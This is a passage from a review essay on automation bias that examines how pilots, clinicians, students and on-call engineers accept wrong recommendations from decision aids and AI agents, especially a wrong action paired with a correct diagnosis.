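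*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) used deliberately wrong advice but didn't separate the diagnosis from the action. In the experiment, 59 nurses and 9 physicians saw an AI's diagnosis and recommendation together and could only accept or reject the pair. They accepted half of the wrong pairs and 84% of the right ones.

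Records from real clinics suggest that wrong treatments deserve more attention than wrong diagnoses. In the Kenyan primary care study described earlier, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, 54 of the AI's 115 potentially harmful responses recommended an inappropriate drug, 17 gave an incorrect diagnosis, and another 37 left out an important alternative diagnosis. The published counts don't show how many of the inappropriate drugs came with a correct diagnosis, or how often clinicians prescribed them. Clinicians' notes from before they consulted the AI also contained more inappropriate drugs (272) than incorrect diagnoses (120), so some of the wrong prescriptions would have happened without it.

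## Aids that report the condition compared with aids that say what to do

The difference between two kinds of cockpit aid matters for the second premise, the claim that belief in a diagnosis carries over too far to the action. A *status display* reports the condition and leaves the pilot to choose the action, while a *command display* tells the pilot what to do. If people too readily accept an action once a machine has proposed it, a mistake should do more harm on a command display than on a status display. Researchers have compared the two in flight simulators and simulated military tasks.

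### Ice on the wing or on the tail

Ice can make an aircraft's wing or its tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the back) stall, meaning that air stops flowing smoothly over the surface, which then loses much of its force. The tailplane normally holds the nose up by pushing the tail down, so when it stalls, the nose drops, often abruptly. Ice on the wing can instead make the aircraft roll without any input from the pilot, as Deters, Dimock and Selig explain in their work on an icing simulator.

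A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose, but from a tailplane stall by pulling the nose up and retracting the flaps, the wing panels extended for landing. Wood (2009), in *NASA video reveals icing’s affect on tailplanes*, points out that the two recoveries are opposites. Using the wrong one makes the stall worse, and a pilot close to landing may have only seconds to recover.

*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93% of whom relied mainly on looking for ice. But pilots can't see every surface from the cockpit and may miss ice on the tailplane, so an aid that senses where the ice is could be very useful.

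Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision-Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested two aids for handling in-flight icing with 27 commercial pilots. They randomly assigned nine pilots to fly with no aid, nine with a status display showing where the ice was, and nine with a command display showing how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 approaches to landing in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking that ice can cause. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had none. The displays were right 70% of the time. The researchers also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

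Both displays helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots using either display did worse than the pilots with no aid. Bragg, Sarter and colleagues report the stall rates for the two displays combined.

| Information from the aid | Stall rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 30.0% |
| Right | 18.1% |
| Wrong | 88.9% |

At these stall rates, an aid that is right 70% of the time leads to an average stall rate of about 39%, which is worse than having no aid. It would have to be right about 83% of the time for pilots to do as well as they do without it. Even that figure may be too low, because pilots might trust a more accurate aid more and stall even more often when it was wrong.

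Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information was especially harmful on the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Both findings make sense if pilots catch errors by comparing the aid with what they know. A pilot whose status display wrongly shows ice on the tail still has to work out what to do, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should with an iced tail. A pilot who reads only "pull up" has less reason to make that comparison, and a pilot who has never met the condition has little to compare with. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and with nine pilots per group it gives only a rough estimate of the difference between the displays.

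The two publications give slightly different advice. Sarter and Schroeder prefer status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable, and they extend this to medicine, space flight and process control. Bragg and colleagues would still use a command display for an urgent problem such as a stall, accepting that it will sometimes be wrong, and a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would have severe consequences. Their advice is hard to apply to a stall close to the ground, because the problem is urgent and a wrong recovery can be fatal.

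### Military decisions

In a 1990 experiment by Crocoll and Coury on a military task, people identified aircraft with an imperfect aid. The aid's errors did more harm when it recommended a decision than when it only gave the status of the aircraft.

In 2007, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 people choose which friendly unit should attack which enemy target in a simulated battle. One version of the aid organised the relevant information, and three others recommended choices in different ways. When the aid was right 80% of the time, its errors lowered accuracy more if it recommended choices than if it organised information. Errors hurt performance with either kind of aid when it was right only 60% of the time.

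The difference may have appeared with the more reliable aid because people who see few errors have less reason to check. Status displays may therefore offer the most protection per error when an AI system is right well over 80% of the time, but neither experiment tested aids that reliable.

### Shutting down the wrong engine

Checklists can also work like commands. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, gave flight crews a simulated emergency that involved shutting down an engine. The researchers compared two kinds of electronic checklist with a paper one, and crews working from memory with crews working from the checklist.

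According to a later review, 75% of crews with an electronic checklist followed it and chose the wrong engine, compared with 25% of crews with a paper one. These percentages mean little without the number of crews. With four crews in each group, for example, the difference would be three crews compared with one.

Mosier and colleagues think an electronic checklist can encourage crews to rely on its account of the engines instead of looking at the engine instruments. They have the same worry about crews who carry out the steps from memory, because in both cases the procedure becomes more automatic and crews gather less information. If they are right, part of the harm from command displays comes from making action quick and easy, and a person who approves a familiar treatment out of habit could make the same mistake without any AI.

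### When the action follows from the diagnosis

In most of these experiments, the aid gave a wrong command because it had misdiagnosed the situation. If it misidentified ice on the wing as ice on the tail, it recommended the recovery for a tailplane stall. No participant saw a correct report of ice on the wing alongside instructions for a tailplane stall, which would match the heartbeat case.

The formula for the database restart shows why this matters. In the icing experiment, the location of the ice almost completely determines the right response, so P(A|D) is close to 1 and P(A|not D) is close to 0. The formula then reduces to:

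**P(action right) ≈ P(D)**

A pilot who is 90% sure that the tail has ice should be about 90% sure that the tailplane recovery is right. Because all of the pilot's confidence in the diagnosis should carry over to the action, the excess carry-over that the second premise describes can't occur here. The pilots who followed wrong advice trusted the aid too much or had no time to check it, but they didn't overestimate how strongly a correct diagnosis supports the action.

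Of the two groups with displays, one saw only a diagnosis and the other saw only an instruction. The comparison shows that a wrong instruction does more harm than a wrong diagnosis. It can't show whether pilots would be more likely to follow a wrong instruction if it came with a correct and convincing diagnosis.

Adding a group that is given the right location and the wrong recovery might not answer the question either. A trained pilot knows which recovery goes with which stall and might notice the mismatch immediately. The doctor in the heartbeat case sees no mismatch, because diltiazem is a standard treatment. A better test would pair a correctly identified problem with its usual response in a case where that response is wrong.

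### A poor route around a real storm

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, came closer to such a test. They gave 30 airline pilots, averaging 9,300 hours of commercial flying, four flights with thunderstorms on or near the planned route. The pilots could see the storms on a weather map, so they knew what the problem was and had to decide how to change the route.

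All the pilots used a computer that displayed the weather and calculated each route's fuel use and arrival time. Ten could only sketch their own routes. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route that met limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as the case began. The table shows how many pilots in each group chose the route initially suggested to the last group or, in the second and fourth cases, a route in the same direction.

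| Flight and suggested route | Sketching only | Suggestions on request | Automatic suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portland to the Chicago area: a reasonable route fairly close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to the Chicago area: the more efficient route, helped by the wind | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio: a poor route between two large storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans: a slightly faster route on the side the storm was moving towards | 5 | 5 | 7 |

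The third flight was the difficult one. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that might have grown together, although a western route was better. In the group that could ask for suggestions, it offered the eastern route to pilots who allowed no turbulence or rain, and the western route to those who allowed a little of each.

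Four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the eastern route chose it, compared with one of the ten who could only sketch. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. The four still deserve attention because they were experienced and understood the problem, and only the computer's plan was wrong.

Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketchers and three of those who could request suggestions, so the automatic group didn't accept the plan blindly. But several of them made the mistake of plotting a western route and rejecting it only because it had moderate turbulence near the end. They then accepted the eastern route without considering that its storms might not behave as forecast. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west.

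These pilots held the alternative to a stricter standard than the machine's plan. This differs from premature closure, because most of them did consider other options, and requiring them to do so would not have helped much. A record of which screens they opened could also look reassuring even if they were still favouring the machine's plan.

But the error didn't depend on the computer's suggestion. The one sketcher who chose the eastern route built it one leg at a time, picking whichever next point looked clearest, and never compared the whole route with a western one. He also said later that the western route was better.

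### What choosing an action makes people look at

The first flight suggests why people who work out an action themselves can see different evidence from people who approve one. Pilots who sketched a route north of the storm had to decide, leg by leg, where to turn back towards their destination. They enlarged the map to do this, and saw how close the shorter route came to the storm's forecast position. Many then asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and six of the ten chose a route that stayed further away.

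Of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion, 18 chose the computer's route, usually after viewing it on a map of the whole country. The route looked fine at that scale, and it was acceptable. But these pilots showed little sign of considering the uncertainty in the forecast, which was the weakness that mattered on the third flight.

Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. All the pilots had access to all the weather information, but they saw different things because their tools gave them different tasks. A doctor who has to choose a drug and a dose may have more reason to look up how well the patient's heart pumps than a doctor who only has to approve diltiazem. The flight-planning results make this plausible, but they don't show that it happens in medicine.

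Working without suggestions also had drawbacks. On the second flight, four of the ten sketchers went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers hadn't looked at the wind map. On the third flight, one sketcher went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the better western route. A good suggestion would have helped these pilots.

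On the third flight, the computer proposed a wrong action for a correctly identified problem, and some pilots accepted it even though they knew what the problem was. But the computer hadn't found the storms for them or argued that the storms were there, so nobody could have accepted the plan because of a convincing diagnosis by the same machine. The same is true of the experiments on antidepressants and sepsis. The flight experiment shows that a proposed action can influence experts by itself, and any test of whether a convincing diagnosis makes people accept the action that follows would have to allow for that effect.

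### Does the pattern hold across studies?

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments appears to support the difference between status and command displays. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the meta-analysis and defends it against critics. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher when a machine takes over more stages of the work or does more within a stage. The "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that more automation helps people more while it works and leaves them worse off when it fails.

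The meta-analysis ranked the versions of the aid in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed. It used Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form is:

**τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs**

A value of 1 means performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means it always got worse. The average was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it broke down. The averages were 0.68 and −0.90 in the experiments where the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action, which is the step from diagnosis to remediation.

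The last figure is weaker evidence than it seems that people have serious problems once a machine starts choosing actions. The method ignores how large an effect is, so an experiment comparing only two versions can score only 1, 0 or −1. Six experiments compared aids that analyse with aids that choose actions, and the −0.90 appears to be the average of just two of them, both from Manzey's research group.

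More importantly, "failure" in these figures means the automation stopped working and people had to do the task themselves. The figures therefore measure whether people kept the skill and awareness to take over, not whether they would follow a wrong recommendation from an aid that still seems to work, as happened in the icing experiment and happens in the heartbeat case.

The meta-analysis counted errors of that second kind as signs of poor situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is going on, and combined them with results from questionnaires and other tests. Awareness tended to fall as automation increased, with an average of −0.29, but only five studies found a loss, while four found no effect and two found an improvement. The pattern in the icing experiment also did not appear in the life-support simulation by Manzey and colleagues, which found no difference in commission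 errors between an aid that stopped at the diagnosis and those that went further.

Most of the participants were students, too. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the lumberjack model on expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. The operators tested a pressure relief system either manually or with one of three levels of help from a computerised procedure system. When a valve failed to close, operators with more automation did not perform worse, and they scored better on the researchers' measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

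Wickens and colleagues object that the aid kept working when the valve failed. A working aid for handling faults could well help at any degree of automation. They also argue that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. With eight crews in each condition, the study could have missed a real loss of performance. The operators also reported feeling more detached from the work as automation increased.

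The first objection is the decisive one for approving AI proposals, because an experiment in which the aid never gives bad advice can't show how often experts accept bad advice. But the critics also have a point. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they regard its application there as an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and question whether results from simple systems can predict performance in complex ones at all.

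Among the experiments on wrong advice, the icing study is the most relevant direct comparison of the two kinds of display with professionals. It gives designers a reason to be cautious about adding instructions to an imperfect diagnosis. But leaving out the instruction might not prevent the error in the heartbeat case. A status display would correctly report atrial fibrillation without recommending a treatment, and a doctor who usually treats atrial fibrillation with diltiazem might order it anyway.

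## Why checking the AI's diagnosis does not always prevent the error

The third premise is that the checks people make before approving an action do not catch the error. To test this, researchers need to know what people looked at before deciding. The life-support simulation introduced earlier provides unusually good evidence because each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, and the computer recorded every click.

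### The life-support simulation

Participants had to order the right repair whenever part of the space capsule's life-support system failed. Nine faults could occur, all in the oxygen or nitrogen supply. Each repair took a minute, while the participant controlled the damaged part by hand. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, so they couldn't give the fault their full attention.

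Participants could click on a tank, flow meter or graph to see its reading for 10 seconds. Manzey and colleagues worked out beforehand which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis. For the hardest faults, participants also had to adjust the system and watch what happened.

In the first experiment, 14 of the 56 students worked without an aid. The researchers split the other 42 equally among the three versions described earlier. Everyone spent a day learning to find the faults by hand and passed a test on the procedures. The researchers told the students with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

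The aids then diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly. For the nineteenth, they gave a wrong diagnosis.

| Help | Result on the nineteenth fault |
| --- | --- |
| No aid | 13 of 14 identified the fault correctly |
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 (42.9%) followed the wrong diagnosis |
| Diagnosis with recommended actions | 7 of 14 (50%) followed it |
| Diagnosis with actions carried out once confirmed | 5 of 14 (35.7%) followed it |

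The differences between the aids amounted to one or two people and were not significant. A real difference could easily go undetected in groups this small, so the result is only weak evidence against the icing experiment's finding that wrong commands did more harm than wrong status reports.

The difference between having an aid and having none is much larger. Part of this difference may come from practice, since the unaided students had diagnosed the previous 18 faults by hand while the others had help. But before anyone had an aid, every group correctly identified 81% to 87% of faults. Many of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis could probably have found the right one themselves.

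### What the participants had checked

The students were still checking. While the aids were working properly, the students opened an average of 93.5% of the readings they needed. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading that contradicted it.

The students who caught the error spent longer on each necessary reading than they had on earlier faults, but they did not open significantly more of them. The students who missed the error spent about as long on each reading as usual. This suggests that the first group noticed the contradiction and slowed down, while the second looked at the same numbers without noticing it. Viewing times can't prove this, because a student who missed the error might have noticed the contradiction and quickly dismissed it.

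Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students, using only the most automated aid. The aid's final diagnosis was wrong. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which fault the aid had named, which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, which would be expected if the aid's diagnosis were right, but the actual flow was much lower. The fifth student reported the contradictory readings correctly but couldn't clearly explain why he had followed the aid anyway. Among the 77 students who caught the error, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

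### Three routes to the error

A person can therefore accept a wrong diagnosis in at least three ways, even when the evidence against it is a click away.

| Route to the error | First experiment (18 errors) | Second experiment (11 errors) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete checking: the person doesn't open all the necessary evidence | 7 | 6 |
| Looking without taking in: the person opens the evidence but doesn't register what it shows | 11, together with discounting | 4 |
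| Discounting: the person knows that the evidence contradicts the aid and follows the aid anyway | Not measured separately | 1 |

Suppose an AI system mistakes a racing heart caused by blood loss for atrial fibrillation. One doctor might check incompletely and never open the heart trace. Another might glance at the trace and see that the beats are fast, but not take in that they are regular, which counts against atrial fibrillation. A third might notice the regular beats but discount them, assuming that the AI is right.

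These mistakes need different remedies. Putting the trace on the same screen as the diagnosis would help doctors who never open it, but might do little for those who only glance at it. Requiring doctors to open the trace before approving would have the same weakness, and the hospital's records would show a completed check even when the doctor had only glanced.

How often each route leads to the error seems to vary a lot between studies. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) used a similar simulation with 23 students, and 74% of them followed a wrong diagnosis. About 80% of those who followed it had skipped some of the checks, compared with 13 of the 29 participants who erred in the two later experiments.

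Some evidence suggests that people can look at information without taking it in, but that evidence is limited. It comes mainly from four students, whom the researchers questioned after they had made their decisions. A student might have noticed the low flow, followed the aid anyway, and later remembered the flow as normal because that fitted the decision.

Work with simpler tasks also suggests that people rarely discount evidence once they have taken it in. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 40 students used a basic flight simulator with an aid that told them when to press certain buttons. They knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong. On average, they still followed 3.9 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

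The students estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%, and they knew that the gauges were more reliable. Overrating the aid therefore doesn't explain their errors. Many of them probably didn't look at the gauges, or didn't look properly, while using a joystick to track a moving target. Opening and interpreting a medical record takes more effort than glancing at a gauge, but a doctor usually has more time.

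Skitka then gave 70 other students a written scenario that included both the computer's and the gauges' readings, so they did not have to check the gauges themselves. The students imagined hearing a bang in flight and smelling smoke. The computer indicated a fire in one engine, and the gauges indicated that the other engine was failing. Each student made 18 choices, with different figures for how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to 1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable.

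These students didn't generally prefer the computer when they could see the conflict. But the scenario also gave them the exact reliability of each source, which a doctor or engineer seldom knows. A persuasive explanation might also have given them a reason to dismiss the gauges. The result supports showing people the conflicting evidence directly, but it doesn't establish that they would always use it well.

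Two more scenarios showed a preference for acting. In one, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. For half of them, the computer recommended a shutdown while the gauges looked normal, and for the other half it was the reverse. In both groups, students followed the source that called for a shutdown in a little over two-thirds of their choices. This may have been sensible, since an unnecessary shutdown only cuts off some electricity, while an overheating reactor can do far more harm. The preference would be more worrying in situations like the heartbeat case, where the proposed action can also do serious harm.

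### Remembering evidence that was not there

Professionals can also misremember the evidence behind an action. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in simulated flights with highly automated cockpits. During one flight, the crew alerting system displayed a false engine fire message. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway.

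The pilots who shut down the engine made a mistake by their own standard. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine on. Their answers undercut the possible defence that it is better to lose a healthy engine than to leave a burning one running.

False memories may explain why the pilots didn't think they had broken the rule. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A pilot who remembers a second sign of fire will believe that the shutdown followed the rule. The students who recalled a normal nitrogen flow made a similar mistake, and in both cases the false memory agreed with the machine.

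We can't tell from these memories when the mistake happened. Pilots may have thought they saw the cues at the time, or filled them in later while explaining what they had done. Either way, a person's own account is poor evidence that they checked an AI's proposal. If a hospital asks doctors to confirm that they have "reviewed the supporting evidence", some may sincerely say yes when they haven't.

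Making people accountable for their decisions did not clearly prevent errors in this study. The researchers told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

### When a perfect check cannot find the error

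In all these experiments, careful checking could have prevented the error, because the evidence people were supposed to check contradicted the machine. But in the heartbeat case, the diagnosis is right, so checking it more carefully only confirms it.

A small change to the life-support simulation would create the same problem. Suppose the aid correctly reports a leaking nitrogen valve, but the standard repair is unsafe because another part of the system is already under strain. A student opens every reading needed to confirm the leak, takes in all of them and gives each its proper weight. The student avoids all three routes to the error but still approves the wrong repair. The student's checking would be perfect by Manzey and colleagues' measure, which covers only the readings needed to verify the diagnosis.

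This conclusion is an inference. The real simulation never paired a right diagnosis with a wrong action, and each fault had one correct repair, so confirming the fault also confirmed the repair. Nobody observed what students would do if the diagnosis were right but the repair were wrong. Some might look beyond the diagnosis and notice the strain on the other part.

But one result suggests that experience could make this less likely. Manzey and colleagues counted both the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis and others that were useful but not essential. As the first experiment went on, students opened fewer of the non-essential readings but kept opening nearly all the essential ones. The researchers reasonably call this efficient, since it saved effort without weakening the check of the diagnosis. In a case like the modified one, though, a reading that seems unnecessary for the diagnosis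 could be the one that rules out the repair. Similarly, a doctor who learns that the heart trace is enough to confirm atrial fibrillation could stop opening old ultrasound reports.

In the database example, the diagnosis is right 70% of the time. With the other figures used earlier, 410 out of 1,000 proposals would be for a wrong restart. Of these, 270 would be based on a wrong diagnosis and 140 on a right one. An engineer who checked every diagnosis perfectly, and refused whenever it was wrong, would stop the 270 but still approve the 140.

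Now suppose the AI improves until 95% of its diagnoses are right, while the other figures stay the same. Wrong restarts fall to 235, but only 45 of them come with a wrong diagnosis. The engineer, still checking every diagnosis perfectly, now catches about a fifth of the wrong restarts instead of two-thirds, and approves 190 instead of 140. The better AI still helps anyone who would approve every proposal, because fewer proposals are wrong overall. But checking the diagnosis becomes a much less useful safeguard as diagnoses improve, unless the AI also gets better at choosing actions.

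### Training people by letting the aid fail

The best-supported way to get people to check diagnoses better is to let them experience the aid's mistakes. In the second life-support experiment, half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. When it was wrong again at the end, two of these 44 students (4.5%) followed it, compared with nine of the 44 (about 20%) who had not seen it fail before.

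The early failure also had a lasting effect on checking. Students' trust in the aid dropped sharply and recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking didn't decline as their trust returned. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who hadn't seen a failure, and didn't take significantly longer to decide.

Errors were not more common after a long run of correct diagnoses, although the researchers had expected them to be. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did after 20. The difference was not significant, and a two-hour session can't show what happens after months of reliable service. Both of the students who erred despite having seen the aid fail had since seen 20 correct diagnoses. The protection gained from seeing a failure might therefore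 fade, but two people are too few to tell.

The bigger limitation is that the lesson seems to apply only to the kind of failure people have experienced. During training, Bahner and colleagues let about half of their students see the aid fail to raise an alarm for two of ten faults. They only told the others that failures might occur. When the aid later missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only been told about failures missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. The gap disappeared at the next missed fault, probably because by then everyone had experienced one.

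The training made almost no difference to how often students followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong. Both groups had checked only about 60% of the relevant readings for earlier diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but were no more watchful when the aid raised no alarm. The 2008 experiment had 23 students and could have missed a modest benefit, but together the two results are good evidence that people learn to distrust a specific function rather than the whole machine.

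Distrusting an AI only on the task where it failed is often sensible, because a system can be good at one task and bad at another. But it creates a problem for training people who approve AI proposals. If doctors respond this way, one who has seen an AI misread heart traces will look at heart traces more carefully but may check its choice of drugs no more than before. The training would need to include cases where the diagnosis is right and the drug is wrong. None of the experiments here tested that kind of training. It could also make doctors reject more good proposals, so a trial would have to count both bad proposals approved and good ones rejected.

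Telling people to check is easier than exposing them to realistic failures, but it seems to help less. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students used the flight simulator, alone or in pairs, and the aid gave six wrong instructions. The experimenters told some students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and told others that they had to. A third group also learned about the errors people tend to make with automated aids and how to avoid them.

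| Training | Average number of wrong instructions followed, out of six |
| --- | --- |
| Told that they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify | 3.31 |
| Told to verify, and taught about the typical errors | 2.59 |

Teaching students about the errors was the only change that made a significant difference, and those students still followed over 40% of the wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to every message from the aid had no measurable effect, and neither did adding a second crew member. These results don't support relying on a reminder beside the approval button or on a second person who sees the same screen.

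It is less clear whether such training works with current AI systems. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had no untrained group, so it can't settle the question. Modern systems also differ from the life-support aid, which named a fault without giving reasons for it. A language model can quote the readings that support its diagnosis, which makes them easier to find but may also tempt people to check the quotation instead of the record. When the diagnosis is right but the action is wrong, even accurate quotations could be unhelpful if they all concern the diagnosis.

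## Approving fixes proposed by AI software agents

When an online service fails, some companies now have an AI agent start investigating before an engineer does. The agent reports what went wrong and may recommend a fix. This is very close to the database case, so it should be a good setting for testing whether a convincing diagnosis leads people to approve a bad fix. But so far researchers have mostly measured the quality of the diagnosis.

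### One message for the diagnosis and the fix

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an agent of the same name for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. When an alert goes off, ARGUS queries the live system and posts a report in the engineers' chat channel. The report explains the alert, names the root cause, describes how it led to the failure and lists the evidence. It then gives a summary, followed by numbered fixes and a confidence label. ARGUS can't change anything itself, so an engineer has to carry out any fix.

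An engineer who reads from top to bottom sees a detailed argument for the cause before reaching the fixes. But one engineer routinely skipped to the summary and then went back to the top.

The confidence label is easy to misread because it comes straight after the fixes. A fixed rule sets it from the share of the agent's queries that succeeded and how many kinds of background material the agent found, such as reports of similar incidents. The label therefore rates how well the agent gathered evidence, not the diagnosis, and still less the fix.

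Senja and colleagues tested ARGUS by causing ten faults in a test system. ARGUS named the right cause every time, although two of the diagnoses received only partial credit. Seven of the ten reports had fixes that an engineer could carry out as written, one had partly usable fixes, and two had fixes that failed the test. Under the published rule, all three reports with flawed fixes received the top label, "Very High", but only four of the seven with sound fixes did. The other three received "High". Ten cases are too few to show that the label misleads in general, but anyone who took it as a rating of the fix would have trusted three flawed fixes more than three sound ones.

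Before proposing one of the failed fixes, ARGUS correctly diagnosed that the system couldn't start a program because its settings named a version that didn't exist. ARGUS then recommended searching for the program in Amazon's online registry, but the program came from Docker Hub. The search would have wasted time without damaging anything. Two raters scored the fix as fully usable, and only an on-call engineer who reviewed the scores noticed the mistake. The raters weren't deciding whether to run the command, but the case shows how a wrong fix can look fine beside a correct diagnosis.

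The researchers also interviewed six on-call engineers. All six used the diagnosis to form their first idea of the problem and said they questioned the fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it". This engineer's doubts about the fixes seem to have reduced their trust in the whole report, which is the opposite of trust in the diagnosis carrying over to the fixes. But the engineers were discussing sample reports in an interview, and they might behave differently under pressure during an outage.

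### One cause, several possible fixes

Engineers can often respond to the same root cause in several ways. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that slows down after a routine update. An agent might propose switching off the new feature or sending traffic elsewhere.

The risks can differ a lot. Suppose the AI in the database case correctly finds that a new release of one program never closes its connections. An engineer could consider at least three actions.

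| Action | Why it might help | How it might do harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revert to the previous release | It removes the faulty code | The old release may be unable to read data that the new one has saved |
| Send users to another data centre | It is quick and usually easy to undo | The other site may become overloaded, or have the same faulty release |
| Restart the database | It frees every connection at once | It cuts off every other program, and the connections soon run out again |

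The diagnosis is the same in every row, so the choice of fix depends on other facts, such as whether the new release has changed the stored data.

A diagnosis can also be right but too shallow to identify the fix. One of the engineers described a real incident in which ARGUS correctly reported that the system couldn't download a program. An automatic clean-up policy had deleted the program, so trying the download again wouldn't have worked. ARGUS had no access to the Amazon settings that would have shown the deletion, and its report didn't mention this lack of access.

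Some actions make sense before anyone knows the cause of a failure. For example, moving users away from a failing site can help regardless of why it is failing. In the earlier formula, P(A|not D) is then almost as high as P(A|D), so even a very convincing diagnosis should barely change an engineer's confidence in that action.

The result of an action can also test the diagnosis. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent that investigates failures at Meta, notes that if reverting a change doesn't restore the service, the change is less likely to be the only cause. Approving a fix that may be wrong is therefore sometimes reasonable, if the fix takes little effort and is easy to undo.

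### What the evaluations measured

Diviner leaves the choice of fix entirely to people. Ghosh and colleagues scored its investigations against the causes that engineers later settled on. It identified the exact cause in 45% of cases and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. It also averaged 80% on a measure of how well the evidence supported its claims, but none of these scores covers the choice of fix.

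In groups that had prepared instructions for Diviner about their own services, engineers resolved incidents about 52% faster when the agent had helped. In groups without such instructions, the improvement was between zero and 10%. A wrong fix usually delays recovery, so the 52% gain is some evidence that harmful wrong fixes were not common. But the comparison wasn't randomized, and differences in staffing or incident type could explain part of the gain.

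Neither evaluation recorded how often engineers approved a wrong fix. The same imbalance exists across the field, where Bilal and colleagues conclude from their review that the evidence is fairly strong for agents that retrieve information and diagnose problems, but much less complete for agents that change systems.

### Judging a patch with an explanation of the bug

More direct evidence comes from experiments on patches, which are code changes meant to fix a bug. *A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"* (2014) argues that judging a patch requires understanding both the cause of the bug and the patch's possible side effects. The essay criticises an experiment in which students and developers rated patches to programs they didn't know, arguing that they could judge little more than whether the code looked good. An explanation of the bug helps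 reviewers understand its cause but may not cover the patch's side effects.

An experiment in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) comes closest to testing how people judge a software fix that follows a diagnosis. It used AutoSD, a tool in which a language model suggests a cause, tests it by running the code, and repeats this up to three times before writing a patch. Fourteen students and six professional developers each judged six patches, three of them with AutoSD's reasoning. For every patch, they saw the faulty code and the test that had revealed the bug. All the patches passed that test, but two of each person's six were wrong.

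Participants judged seven of the 12 patches more accurately with the explanation and two less accurately, and they took about as long either way. They also did better on two wrong patches from real software, so they weren't just approving anything that came with reasons. On one of the two patches where accuracy fell, the participants who answered wrongly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. On the other, the explanation made people more cautious, and they said they needed more information.

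The results are encouraging but weak. Only about five people judged each patch with the explanation and about five without it, and a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Participants judged only the patches, so the experiment can't show whether they believed the diagnosis or whether that belief affected their verdicts.

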